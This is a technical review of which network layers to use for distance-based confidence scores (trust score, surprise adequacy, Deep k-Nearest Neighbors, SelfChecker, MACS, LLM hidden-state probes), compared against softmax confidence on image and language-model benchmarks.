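PCA may have favoured the late layers. An early layer of Inception-v3 can output several hundred thousand numbers per image, while the last pooling layer outputs 2,048, so reducing both to 20 dimensions is a much larger cut for the early layer. The directions that PCA keeps may also reflect brightness and background in an early layer, whereas in a late layer they are more likely to reflect differences between the classes. Twenty directions are enough to capture those differences, because the averages of 20 classes span at most 19 dimensions.

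The choice of classes may also have favored layers near the output. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many similar breeds of dog. A random sample of 20 classes contains few pairs that similar, so the fine detail that early layers preserve probably matters less than it would with all 1,000.

### The published test

The October 2018 version of Jiang and colleagues' paper does not include the ten-layer experiment. The draft sent for review seems to have included it, since one reviewer called a comparison of deeper and lower layers "cool".

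Jiang and colleagues tested networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. They computed the trust score from the logits, from the penultimate layer, and from the penultimate layer after PCA had reduced it to 20 numbers, from 128 in the MNIST network and 512 in the others. Turning on the density filter didn't improve the score.

They saw little difference between these representations. They concluded that for high-dimensional data the trust score may offer little or no improvement over the network's own confidence, and they called CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". Yet they write in their related-work section that more-processed layers generally work better. The published image experiments include no early or middle layer and no trust score on raw pixels, so they cannot support that claim. The sentence is probably left over from the earlier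 version.

The published test covers only the last two layers, so it doesn't contradict the earlier test either. A score could level off between those two layers whether it had improved steadily through the network until then or had peaked in the middle and already declined.

The two layers are also closely related, because only a weighted sum separates them. A trust score on the logits still differs from MSP. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give the first class a probability of 88%, even though the two points are 14.1 apart. Computing this score requires only output access and the ability to run a reference set through the classifier.

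Some of the four networks were better suited to comparing layers than others. The MNIST network made only 93 mistakes on its 10,000 test images (99.07% accuracy), so a modest difference between layers could easily be noise. The CIFAR-100 network made 2,952 mistakes, so having too few can't explain the negative result there. Dimension alone can't explain it either, because the CIFAR-10 network had the same basic architecture and a penultimate layer of the same size. It may matter more that CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and that every prediction has 99 rival classes, at least one of which is likely to be close.

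### Distance-based surprise adequacy

Around the same time, a very similar score appeared in software testing. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, wanted to choose inputs that would test a network thoroughly. They proposed measuring how "surprising" an input is, meaning how much its activations differ from those of the training data. For classifiers, they defined a distance-based version called DSA.

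Let r be the training example closest to the input x among those in x's predicted class, with every distance measured between activations. The two scores are then

DSA = d(x, r) / d(r, nearest example of another class)

trust score = d(x, nearest example of another class) / d(x, r)

Both formulas use the distance from x to r, but DSA measures the distance to the other class from r rather than from x, as the trust score does. DSA also inverts the trust score's ratio, so a high DSA is a warning.

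Two points on a line show the effect of changing the starting point. The only example of the predicted class is at 0, and the only example of another class is at 4.

| Position of the input | Trust score | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 2.33 | 0.75 |
| −100 | 1.04 | 25 |

DSA is the same at 3 and at −3, although the input at 3 is close to the other class and the input at −3 is farther from it. The trust score flags only the input at 3. At −100, the two distances that the trust score compares are nearly equal, while DSA is very high and would keep rising with distance. DSA is therefore better for finding unfamiliar inputs, and the trust score is better for finding inputs that fit another class better than the predicted one.

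If both scores use the same examples, the triangle inequality limits how far they can disagree:

1/DSA − 1 ≤ trust score ≤ 1/DSA + 1

If DSA is 0.25, the trust score is between 3 and 5, and the table contains both extremes. The trust score can be below 1 only if DSA is above 0.5. The two scores therefore give much the same information for inputs very close to their predicted class.

DSA also groups the training examples by the network's predictions rather than their true labels. If the network classifies a training photograph of a dog as a cat, DSA counts it as a cat. DSA therefore needs no labels, but it checks the network only against the network's own predictions.

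### Layer by layer

Adversarial inputs are ordinary images with small changes, usually too small for people to notice, that make a network misclassify them. Earlier work had assumed that the last hidden layer was the most useful for detecting them. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption by altering 10,000 test images with each of five attack methods and computing DSA at every layer. For each layer, they trained a simple detector on 1,000 original and 1,000 altered images, then measured its AUROC on the remaining 9,000 of each.

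These are the results for their CIFAR-10 network, in which they measured 11 layers:

| Attack | First layer | Deepest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.650 | 0.704 | 0.833 (4th) |
| BIM-A | 0.623 | 0.707 | 0.714 (10th) |
| BIM-B | 0.616 | 0.905 | 0.905 (11th) |
| JSMA | 0.739 | 0.905 | 0.905 (11th) |
| C&W | 0.791 | 0.945 | 0.945 (11th) |

The deepest layer was best for three attacks and nearly best for another. For FGSM, which alters the image in a single step, it did much worse than the fourth layer. Results did not always improve steadily with depth; for BIM-B, the AUROC fell from 0.833 at the seventh layer to 0.712 at the eighth before rising again. Kim and colleagues concluded that DSA benefits from a deeper layer.

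Their smaller MNIST network showed no such trend. All four layers had an AUROC above 0.97 for all five attacks, and the deepest layer had the lowest AUROC for four of the attacks.

The trend also depends on the score. Kim and colleagues tried a second measure of surprise on the same networks. It estimates how densely the training activations surround the input instead of comparing two distances, and it showed no consistent advantage for deeper layers. On the C&W attack against MNIST, it reached at least 0.99 in each of the first three layers but only 0.38, which is worse than guessing, in the deepest layer, where DSA reached 0.99. The deepest layer evidently still contained the class information, but the density estimate did not capture it.

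This is only indirect evidence about ordinary mistakes. The detectors had to tell altered images from original ones, and the CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 18% of the originals. Flagging one of those mistakes would have lowered a detector's score. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on unaltered test images with higher surprise, but they didn't repeat that test for each layer.

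### The penultimate layer as the default

Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, used DSA to rank ordinary mistakes. They trained four networks on MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwriting. The networks' accuracy on EMNIST ranged from 73% to 96%. They sorted the test images from most to least suspicious and scored the order by how early the mistakes appeared. A perfect order scores 100, and a random one would score between about 51 and 58, depending on the network's error rate.

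| Network | Softmax | DSA, last layer | DSA, last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.8 | 94.3 | 92.8 |
| B | 91.1 | 91.0 | 87.1 |
| C | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| D | 87.9 | 88.1 | 87.8 |

The softmax score here is the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. Adding the second-to-last layer made DSA worse for three of the four networks, and considerably worse for network B. This gives some support for using the last layer alone. But DSA on the last layer beat the softmax score only on network D, and by just 0.2 points.

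Byun and colleagues left out the earlier layers because their hardware could not handle such long lists of activations, although they thought middle layers might work better. Late layers probably became the usual choice partly because they require less memory and computation. In a VGG-16 network for CIFAR images, the first layer outputs 65,536 numbers per image and the penultimate layer 512. At four bytes per number, the activations of 50,000 reference images take up about 13 gigabytes for the first layer and 0.1 gigabytes for the penultimate layer. Every search also has to go through these activations. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) lists the computation this requires, which grows with both the training set and the test set, among the known weaknesses of DSA.

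The same review lists the need to choose a layer as another weakness. Always using the penultimate layer avoids that choice. This layer is easy to find in almost any classifier, and using it requires no tuning on labelled mistakes. Comparisons with newer methods still include the surprise measures, as in *MetaSel* (2025), a paper on selecting test inputs. But people use the penultimate layer by default partly because it is convenient, so its use is not evidence that it is the best layer, and much of the literature reports results only for late layers.

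The default layer is also the closest to the network's decision, so it is especially likely to share the network's errors, as it did when Dey and Islam trained a network on corrupted labels.

### Hidden states in a language model

A more recent argument for depth comes from language models. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, judged whether a model had solved a problem correctly by comparing its hidden states with those from past successes and failures. Their method works as follows:

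1. Have the model write 32 solutions to each of many competition maths problems, and check which final answers are right.
2. For each solution, record the hidden state at every layer just before the written reasoning begins and again when it ends. Subtract the first from the second, which leaves the change that took place during the reasoning.
3. Average the changes over 10,000 correct solutions to get a success centroid, and over 10,000 incorrect ones to get a failure centroid. Each centroid has one list of numbers per layer.
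4. For a new solution, measure the distance to each centroid at every layer and average over the layers. If the success centroid is closer, predict that the solution is correct.

Liang and colleagues then measured the distance between the two centroids at each layer. It rose with depth and was typically largest in the final layers.

This measurement is weaker evidence than it appears, because it ignores how widely the solutions scatter around each centroid. If the centroids are 1 apart in an early layer and 10 apart in a late one, and the scatter also grows tenfold, the groups overlap just as much in both. This could easily happen, since each layer of a typical language model adds its output to a running total, which tends to grow from layer to layer. Liang and colleagues also plotted the solutions in two dimensions, which shows the scatter. Successes and failures largely overlapped in the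 early layers, began to separate in the middle and formed compact clusters at the end. These plots support the trend better, although they show only two directions out of thousands.

The method averages over all layers, so its accuracy is weak evidence about which layers matter most. If the values are larger in late layers, those layers dominate the average. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the method judged 80.9% of a small model's solutions correctly, when 45% of all the solutions were right. For a stronger model its accuracy was 81.1%, only slightly above the 79.2% it would have scored by calling every solution correct.

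The separation also depended on training. It was clear in models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers over wrong ones, but weak in models trained only to imitate good solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest that imitation gives a model too little exposure to wrong answers. A layer's depth may therefore not be enough on its own to separate right answers from wrong ones.

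A more basic difference is that Liang and colleagues compared successes with failures, while a trust score compares one class with another. A late layer can separate cats from dogs almost perfectly and still place a misclassified dog among the cats. Applying their method to a classifier would require a set of known mistakes for each pair of true and predicted classes. The CIFAR-10 network that Jiang and colleagues used made 644 mistakes on its test set. Ten classes allow 90 such pairs, so each would have about seven examples on average.

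## The case for a middle layer or several layers

When a network makes a mistake, its penultimate layer may already reflect the wrong answer. Suppose it labels a dog as a cat. Halfway through the network, the dog's nearest reference examples are mostly dogs, but in the penultimate layer they are nearly all cats. A trust score from the penultimate layer would be high despite the mistake, while one from the middle layer would be low. The case for using a middle layer, or several layers at once, depends on how common such mistakes are.

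Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue for measuring distance in every layer. They reason that a picture of a dog is in the right class when it enters the network, so if the network classifies it as a cat, some layer must have moved it towards the cats. But the picture's nearest neighbours in pixels may be cats on a similar sofa, and there may be no layer at which most of its neighbours are dogs. Only experiments can show how often the layers disagree when the network is wrong.

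### Correct answers that later layers lose

*Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) attached six small classifiers to the hidden layers of image networks, after roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's computation. Its main example was a VGG-16 network for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Only the added classifiers were trained. The network's own weights were frozen, so its predictions stayed the same.

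The network was wrong on 41% of the test images. For about two-fifths of those mistakes (16% of the test images), at least one of the internal classifiers had the right answer. In some networks the share reached half. Kaya and colleagues call this overthinking. In one case, the first internal classifier recognised a banana from its overall shape, but the exposed tip seems to have led the final layer to classify it as ice cream.

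These figures overstate how many mistakes a detector could catch. Six extra guesses make it more likely that at least one is right, but nobody knows in advance which guess to believe. Internal classifiers also disagree with the network when the network is right. The first internal classifier was correct on only 24% of the images, while the full network was correct on 59%. Flagging every disagreement between them would therefore have flagged well over half of the network's correct predictions.

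Kaya and colleagues instead measured how much the internal classifiers disagreed with the final layer. Their confusion score adds up the absolute differences between each internal classifier's probabilities and the final layer's, across all six internal classifiers. If an internal classifier gives cat 0.4 and dog 0.6 and the final layer gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, that classifier contributes 1.0. Only 5.5% of the mistakes had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, whereas 24% had a higher MSP.

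That comparison favours confusion, but it is not quite fair. The two averages may cut off different shares of the correct predictions, so one score may catch more mistakes partly by raising more false alarms. An AUROC would have avoided this problem, but the paper doesn't give one.

The clearest example of late layers losing the correct answer is a sabotaged network that Kaya and colleagues examined. It had a backdoor, a hidden flaw that made it label almost any image a dog if a small white square appeared in the corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38%, and the network's final output only 12%. Ordinary mistakes may not develop so late, but the experiment shows that a middle layer can still hold class information that has almost vanished from the output.

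### How early a prediction settles

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, used nearest neighbours instead of trained internal classifiers. They had the 30 nearest training examples vote on the class at the input, at several hidden layers and at the softmax. The prediction depth is the first point where the vote, and every vote after it, matches the network's final answer. If the votes are horse, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat and the network predicts "cat", the prediction depth is at the fourth vote rather than the second, because the third vote is "dog".

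They trained 250 networks on each dataset, holding out a different random tenth of the training data each time. Predictions on held-out images were more likely to be correct when they settled in earlier layers. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) includes this measure in a tool that shows how hard each image is for a network.

Comparing layers can't catch a mistake if the layers settle on the wrong class early, though. Baldock and colleagues found images that most of the 250 networks put in the same wrong class, with the votes agreeing from an early layer onward. Predictions that settle early also tend to have a wider gap between the top class and the others at the output, so prediction depth partly repeats information already in the network's probabilities.

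The same paper's experiments support the view that early layers learn general patterns and later layers memorise individual training examples, which is a reason to prefer a middle layer to a late one. For one kind of difficult image, classifying from the activations of a single middle layer was much more accurate than using the network's own prediction. Memorising would explain why Dey and Islam's corrupted network placed so many mislabelled dogs among the cats in its penultimate layer, and a middle layer might have exposed more of them.

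### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel turned disagreement across layers into a score. Their method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, works as follows:

1. Run the training data through the network and store the activations at every layer.
2. For a new input, find the k training examples with the most similar activations at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75, cosine similarity and a fast approximate search.
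3. For each possible class, count the neighbours that carry a different label and add the counts over all the layers. This total is the class's nonconformity.
4. Compute the same total for the true class of each example in a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training.
5. For each possible class, find the share of calibration examples whose total is at least as high as the new input's. Predict the class with the largest share. That share is the prediction's credibility.

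In symbols, the nonconformity of input x with class j is

α(x, j) = Σₗ (number of neighbours of x at layer l whose label is not j)

Here is an example with three layers and ten neighbours at each. The network has predicted "cat".

| Layer | Cats | Dogs | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Middle | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Late | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total neighbours with a different label | 14 | 17 | 29 |

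For "cat", the total is 7 + 6 + 1 = 14. Suppose the calibration set has 200 examples, of which 16 have a total of 14 or more, 6 have 17 or more and none reaches 29. The shares are then 8% for "cat", 3% for "dog" and 0% for "horse". The method still predicts "cat", but with a credibility of only 8%. The late layer alone would give no sign of a problem, because nine of the ten neighbours there are cats.

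Papernot and McDaniel also define a "confidence", which is 1 minus the second-largest share. Here it is 97%, because the calibration data give little support to any other class. A prediction can therefore have high confidence but low credibility, and credibility is the one to use as a warning.

The calibration set gives credibility a meaningful scale but hardly affects the ranking. A higher total never gives a higher share, so sorting predictions by credibility is the same as sorting them by the total, apart from ties. Someone who only wants to rank predictions could skip steps 4 and 5.

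Step 3 gives every layer the same weight, which can work badly. Papernot and McDaniel found that neighbours in early layers have more mixed labels than neighbours in late layers, even for ordinary images. Suppose correct predictions typically have 2 mismatched neighbours in a late layer and mistakes have 12. If an early layer adds between 40 and 70 mismatches more or less at random, it will obscure that difference.

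The published tests provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes. The method classified images about as accurately as the networks themselves, with 90.9% against 90.6% on the house numbers of SVHN, for example. Papernot and McDaniel plotted accuracy at each level of credibility on ordinary test images, which tests the score's calibration but not how well it ranks correct classifications above mistakes. They also looked for images that the method put in the "wrong" class with high credibility, and found that some were mislabelled in the datasets.

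They put more weight on unfamiliar inputs. When a digit classifier received images of letters, the average credibility was 6%, compared with an average softmax probability of 33%. These averages aren't directly comparable, because credibility is a rank among ordinary inputs and can be low even for a correct prediction to which the network gives 95% probability. To compare the scores, one would need to know how much each score's values for letters overlap with its values for digits.

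### SelfChecker

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) introduced SelfChecker, which chooses which layers to use. The idea came from Kaya and colleagues' finding that internal layers can hold a correct answer that the final layer changes.

1. For every class and every layer, estimate how densely the training examples of that class fill the space of activations. The estimate places a small bell curve on each example and adds the curves up.
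2. For a new input, find the class with the highest density at each layer. This is the layer's inferred class.
3. Sort a labelled validation set by the class that the network predicted. For each predicted class, try every possible combination of layers and keep the one that gives the best alarms.
4. When the network makes a new prediction, look up the combination for that class. If at least half of its layers infer a different class, raise a provisional alarm.
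5. Use a second choice of layers to propose an alternative answer. Cancel the alarm if the proposal matches the network's prediction. If there was no alarm but the proposal differs, raise one.

In the example with cats and dogs, suppose the densities favour the same classes as the neighbours. SelfChecker then infers dog, dog and cat from the three layers. Two of the three differ from the network's prediction, so SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm. A similar vote with trust scores could count the layers where the score is below 1.

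Step 3 measures alarms by the F1 score, which is high only when the alarms catch many mistakes and few of them are false. A network with 8 layers has 255 combinations of layers to search, one with 16 has 65,535, and one with 20 has over a million.

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten pairings of a network with an image dataset. On average, it raised an alarm on 60.56% of the wrong predictions and 2.04% of the correct ones. The share of mistakes it caught ranged from 42% for a small network on pictures of clothing to 84% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was wrong on 783 of 10,000 test images, and SelfChecker's rates for that pairing work out to about 386 correct alarms and 107 false ones, so nearly four in five alarms pointed to a real mistake.

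Three other methods had a lower average F1 score than SelfChecker. One of them, Dissector, which trains extra classifiers on the hidden layers, caught almost as many mistakes (60.13%) but raised false alarms on an average of 7.7% of correct predictions. The comparison left out MSP, so it doesn't show whether SelfChecker beats the simplest method. Xiao and colleagues dismiss softmax probabilities because 75% of the mistakes in one test had an MSP above 70%. But that isn't a reason to leave MSP out, because those mistakes can still have a lower MSP than the correct predictions.

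They also report that agreement between the layers and the final prediction is related to whether that prediction is correct, with a p-value of at most 3 × 10⁻²⁶. With 10,000 images, a rank correlation of only about 0.1 would produce such a p-value, so the relationship is real but may be weak.

The paper does not list the layers that the search selected, so SelfChecker provides no direct evidence that middle layers are best. It does compare three ways of choosing layers. These are the results for VGG-16 on the clothing pictures, where the network made 625 mistakes, without step 5:

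| Layers used | Mistakes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, same number as SelfChecker | 280 | 482 | 37% |
| All layers | 209 | 230 | 48% |
| SelfChecker's choice | 317 | 329 | 49% |

Using every layer caught the fewest mistakes. The layers SelfChecker selected caught one and a half times as many, and the alarms were about as reliable. This supports selecting layers over adding more of them. Step 5 accounts for much of the low false-alarm rate in the headline result. For another network on the same pictures, that step cut false alarms from 323 to 91 and lost only 26 of 402 correct alarms.

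A follow-up, SelfChecker++, searches for layers in the same way and adds an image generator to propose alternative answers. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2022) reports that it caught 63.10% of mistakes with 5.77% false alarms, averaged over a slightly larger set of tests.

### MACS

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and SelfChecker count any disagreement with the prediction against it. But if most cats look like dogs in the early layers, early evidence for "dog" is normal for a cat. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa et al., 2025) describes MACS (Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring), which compares each input's pattern across layers with the usual pattern for its predicted class.

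1. Compress the activations entering each chosen layer. MACS keeps the directions that the layer's weights amplify most, which it finds with a singular value decomposition of the weights.
2. Group the compressed training activations into clusters. An input can belong partly to several clusters.
3. Find the share of each class in each cluster, and use these shares to turn an input's cluster memberships into evidence for each class. If an input belongs 70% to a cluster that is 80% cats and 30% to a cluster that is 10% cats, its evidence for "cat" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.
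4. Put the evidence from all the layers into one table, with a row for each class and a column for each layer. This is the input's classification-map.
5. For each class, combine the maps of the training examples that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. This gives the class's typical map, or proto-map.
6. Score a new prediction by the cosine similarity between the input's map and the proto-map of the predicted class.

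Step 1 differs from PCA. If brightness varies a lot but the layer's weights almost ignore it, PCA keeps it and MACS drops it.

Suppose there are two classes and three layers, and the table gives the evidence for "cat". The evidence for "dog" is the remainder.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| First input | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
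| Second input | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The network predicts "cat" for both inputs, and their late layers are identical. The second input scores lower because its early and middle layers contain more evidence for "dog" than is usual for a cat. The first input's early layer is evenly split between the classes, but this doesn't lower its score because an even split is typical of cats at that layer.

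Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on CIFAR-100 with VGG16 (77.00% accuracy) and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (86.64% accuracy). They used 13 layers of the first and 25 of the second. The table shows how well each score separated ordinary mistakes from correct predictions. "Mistakes accepted" is the share of mistakes that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of correct predictions, so lower is better.

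| Score | AUROC, VGG16 | Mistakes accepted, VGG16 | AUROC, ViT-B/16 | Mistakes accepted, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.83 | 63% | 0.87 | 55% |
| MSP | 0.87 | 65% | 0.90 | 57% |
| DOCTOR | 0.87 | 64% | 0.90 | 58% |

MSP is the top output probability, and DOCTOR, the method of Granese and colleagues, also uses the output probabilities. Both ranked predictions better overall than MACS on both networks, as measured by AUROC, although MACS analyses up to 25 layers. MACS accepted slightly fewer mistakes at the one threshold. Its lead over MSP was two percentage points, or about 46 of VGG16's 2,300 mistakes and 27 of ViT-B/16's 1,336. Capelli and colleagues argue that the result at the threshold matters more in practice, because it is more important to give mistakes a low score than to give correct predictions a high one.

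MACS did slightly better on unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images from photographs of places was 0.85 on VGG16 and 0.88 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.84 for MSP on both. For telling them from images of house numbers, it was 0.81 and 0.90, compared with 0.82 and 0.90 for MSP.

The large gains came on adversarial inputs, and only for some attacks. BIM and PGD push the network towards a confident wrong answer. On VGG16, MSP detected them no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50, while MACS reached 0.78 and 0.79. Two other attacks stop once the wrong class is just ahead, which leaves the top probability low. MSP detected these better than MACS did on VGG16, scoring 0.96 on both attacks, while MACS scored 0.90 and 0.93.

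So the other layers helped most when an attacker had deliberately corrupted the output probabilities. Ordinary mistakes happen without such tampering, so a good AUROC for detecting attacks is poor evidence that a multi-layer score will find ordinary mistakes.

### Middle layers in language models

The most specific evidence for a middle layer comes from language models. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) asked models questions from 16 datasets covering general knowledge, science, maths and programming, and marked each answer right or wrong. They trained a logistic regression at every layer to predict from the model's hidden state whether its upcoming answer would be right.

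In Mistral-7B, a small open model with 32 layers, layer 17 gave the best predictions on average, and accuracy fell gradually in the layers before and after it. Across the Llama models that Cohen and colleagues compared, the most reliable layers were between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. The most reliable layer came several layers earlier in models that had also been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests.

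With the best layer for each dataset, prediction accuracy for Mistral-7B ranged from 55% on one set of maths problems to 78% on questions about facts, compared with 50% for guessing.

This method learns a direction and does not measure distances to neighbours. The direction is the logistic regression's list of weights, which comes from labelled right and wrong answers. (The white-box meta-models of Chen and colleagues also learn from labelled successes and failures.)

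A learned direction can pick up a signal that barely affects distances. Suppose right and wrong answers differ by exactly 1 in a single coordinate, while 1,000 other coordinates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A direction along the first coordinate separates the answers perfectly. But two random points are typically √2000 = 44.72 apart, and a difference of 1 in the informative coordinate raises this only to √2001 = 44.73, which would have little effect on a nearest-neighbour search. Layer 17 may therefore be the best layer for learning a direction but not for computing a trust score.

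The result also seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that the distance between successes and failures was largest in the final layers. Two differences in method could each explain why the best layers don't match. Liang and colleagues measured how hidden states changed over a long written solution, while Cohen and colleagues looked at the state before the answer. Liang and colleagues also measured distance without accounting for scatter, which a trained direction can take into account.

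Most of the learned directions did not transfer to other datasets, where their predictions of mistakes were often close to guessing. However, directions learned from one set of maths problems worked fairly well on other sets. Someone using this method would need marked answers to the kind of question they care about.

### The cost of choosing layers

The main objection to using a middle layer or several layers is that someone has to choose or weight them. The most direct way to do this is to test each option on labelled mistakes, but an accurate classifier makes few. In the SelfChecker experiments, VGG-16 misclassified 1.13% of the MNIST test images. At that rate, 10,000 validation images contain about 113 mistakes, or 11 for each predicted digit, and the search has to use these to choose among 65,535 combinations of layers. A combination that catches 60% of mistakes in the long run will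 often catch from 5 to 8 of those 11 by chance, so the combination that scores highest may just be the luckiest.

Overfitting of this kind does not inflate SelfChecker's published results, because Xiao and colleagues measured them on separate test images. On the clothing pictures, where each class had about 60 mistakes, the chosen layers also beat the random ones on new data, so the search did find better layers. The search was less dependable with less data. SelfChecker's alternative answers slightly improved accuracy on the datasets with ten classes but lowered it by about 0.65 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues partly attributed the drop to having only 100 validation images per class, and found that the alternatives helped when there were more than 200.

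Mistakes on the training data may be a misleading substitute. Capelli and colleagues tested a rival to MACS that measures an input's distance from each class at several layers and learns a weight for each layer. They trained the weights on the network's training-set mistakes and an equal number of correct predictions. The AUROC was only 0.61 on VGG16 and 0.56 on ViT-B/16. One likely reason is that a network has already fitted most of its training images, so the few it still gets wrong are unusual.

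Not every method needs labelled mistakes, as the table shows. All of them need white-box access.

| Method | What it needs besides the network | Are labelled mistakes necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion score | Labelled training data, to train the internal classifiers | No |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | Stored activations of the training data at every layer; 750 to 850 labelled calibration examples | No |
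| SelfChecker | Density estimates for every class and layer; 10,000 labelled validation images | Yes, to choose the layers |
| MACS | Labelled training data, to build the clusters and typical maps | No |
| Learned directions in language models | Questions on which the model's answers are marked right or wrong | Yes, to train the directions |

The methods also differ in speed. Xiao and colleagues criticise nearest-neighbour methods as too slow for large datasets, but a density estimate that places a curve on every training example has a similar problem. SelfChecker took 35 milliseconds on average to check one image. MACS does most of its computation in advance and then needs no search through the training data, yet it added nearly three times the network's running time on VGG16 and about the same again on ViT-B/16.

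Choosing a layer without labelled mistakes has its own drawback, because the layer that classifies most accurately may be useless for detecting mistakes. MACS adjusts the compression and the number of clusters at each layer so that the correct class is among the three with the most evidence as often as possible. This requires only class labels, and a layer for the trust score could be chosen in the same way, by taking the one where a nearest-neighbour rule is most accurate. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 images. At layer A, the nearest-neighbour rule gives the network's answer every time, so it is also right on 90. At layer B, the rule is right on 80 of those 90 images and on 5 of the 10 that the network gets wrong, which makes 85. Choosing by accuracy would select layer A, where the rule never contradicts the network. Disagreements at layer B would flag at least five of the ten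 mistakes, along with ten correct answers.

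## The case that the classifier's own probabilities are enough

A trust score is worth adding to a classifier's probabilities only if the distances contain information that the probabilities lack. Sceptics think they usually don't. If a network is accurate and the data are familiar, the network has already used most of the information about the class in its layers, so the distances mostly repeat what is in the probabilities. They also take more computation.

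### A shrinking advantage

The first evidence for this view came from Jiang and colleagues. They trained a neural network on Digits, a dataset of handwritten digits, for increasing numbers of steps and compared the trust score with the network's confidence at each level of accuracy. Averaged over 20 runs, the trust score did better throughout, but its advantage shrank as accuracy rose. They took this to mean that the trust score adds less when the model is better.

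A simple count shows why this could happen. Suppose a nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on 30 of 1,000 inputs, and never on the same ones as the network. Early in training the network is wrong on 200 inputs, so the two disagree on 230, and the network is wrong in 87% of these cases. Once the network is wrong on only 20 inputs, they disagree on 50 and the network is wrong in 40% of them, so a disagreement is much weaker evidence of a network mistake, even though the rule hasn't changed.

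Part of the shrinkage may also come from using accuracy as the measure. A score can raise the accuracy of the accepted predictions by at most 20 percentage points if the network is right on 80% of inputs, and by at most 2 if it is right on 98%.

The theorem about the trust score has a related limit. It links the score to agreement with the best possible classifier, which, as Jiang and colleagues point out, is not the same as predicting mistakes. Suppose 60% of the scans with a certain appearance come from healthy people and 40% from ill ones. The best possible classifier labels them all healthy and is wrong 40% of the time. A probability of 0.6 warns of those mistakes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trust score will, because the classifier is making the best available choice.

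If a network's probabilities matched the true chances for every input, ranking by MSP would give the highest possible AUROC, and no distance computed from the same inputs could improve on it. Real networks don't achieve this, even when their probabilities are accurate on average. For example, a network might make 100 predictions with 90% confidence and get 90 right. If 49 of the 50 inputs closest to their predicted class are classified correctly, but only 41 of the 50 farther away are, the 90% is correct on average, yet distance separates safer predictions from riskier ones. The sceptical view therefore depends on whether distance can tell apart predictions with the same MSP, and only experiments can show whether it does.

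### Independent comparisons

Between 2019 and 2022, three groups compared MSP with the trust score or its close relative DSA. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, used the code that Google had released and networks modelled on those of Jiang and colleagues. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) then repeated the image classification tests five times each for a longer article, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*. The main text of neither paper names the layer they used for the trust score. These are the average AUROCs from the five runs, including those of ConfidNet, their own method:

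| Network and dataset | MSP | Trust score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer, MNIST | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Small image network, SVHN | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.932 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.872 |

The trust score matched MSP on the simplest network and did worse on the other four, but only the gaps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were clearly larger than the variation between runs. The 2019 paper also tested the scores on a network that labels every pixel in road scenes. The trust score reached 0.68, against 0.84 for MSP. This wasn't a fair test, because Corbière and colleagues had to discard most of the reference pixels to make the search feasible.

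In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores, including the trust score measured in the penultimate layer. They used six medical datasets, with images such as chest X-rays, retina photographs and breast ultrasound scans, and trained most of the networks five times. They measured AUROC and the share of mistakes that go unnoticed when a fifth of the correct predictions raise false alarms. No score consistently beat MSP. The paper plots each score's results without giving exact numbers.

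The trust score did well on four of the datasets but poorly on the chest X-rays and on TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images of kidney cells. When Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the penultimate layer in two dimensions, the classes were less well separated for those two datasets than for the others.

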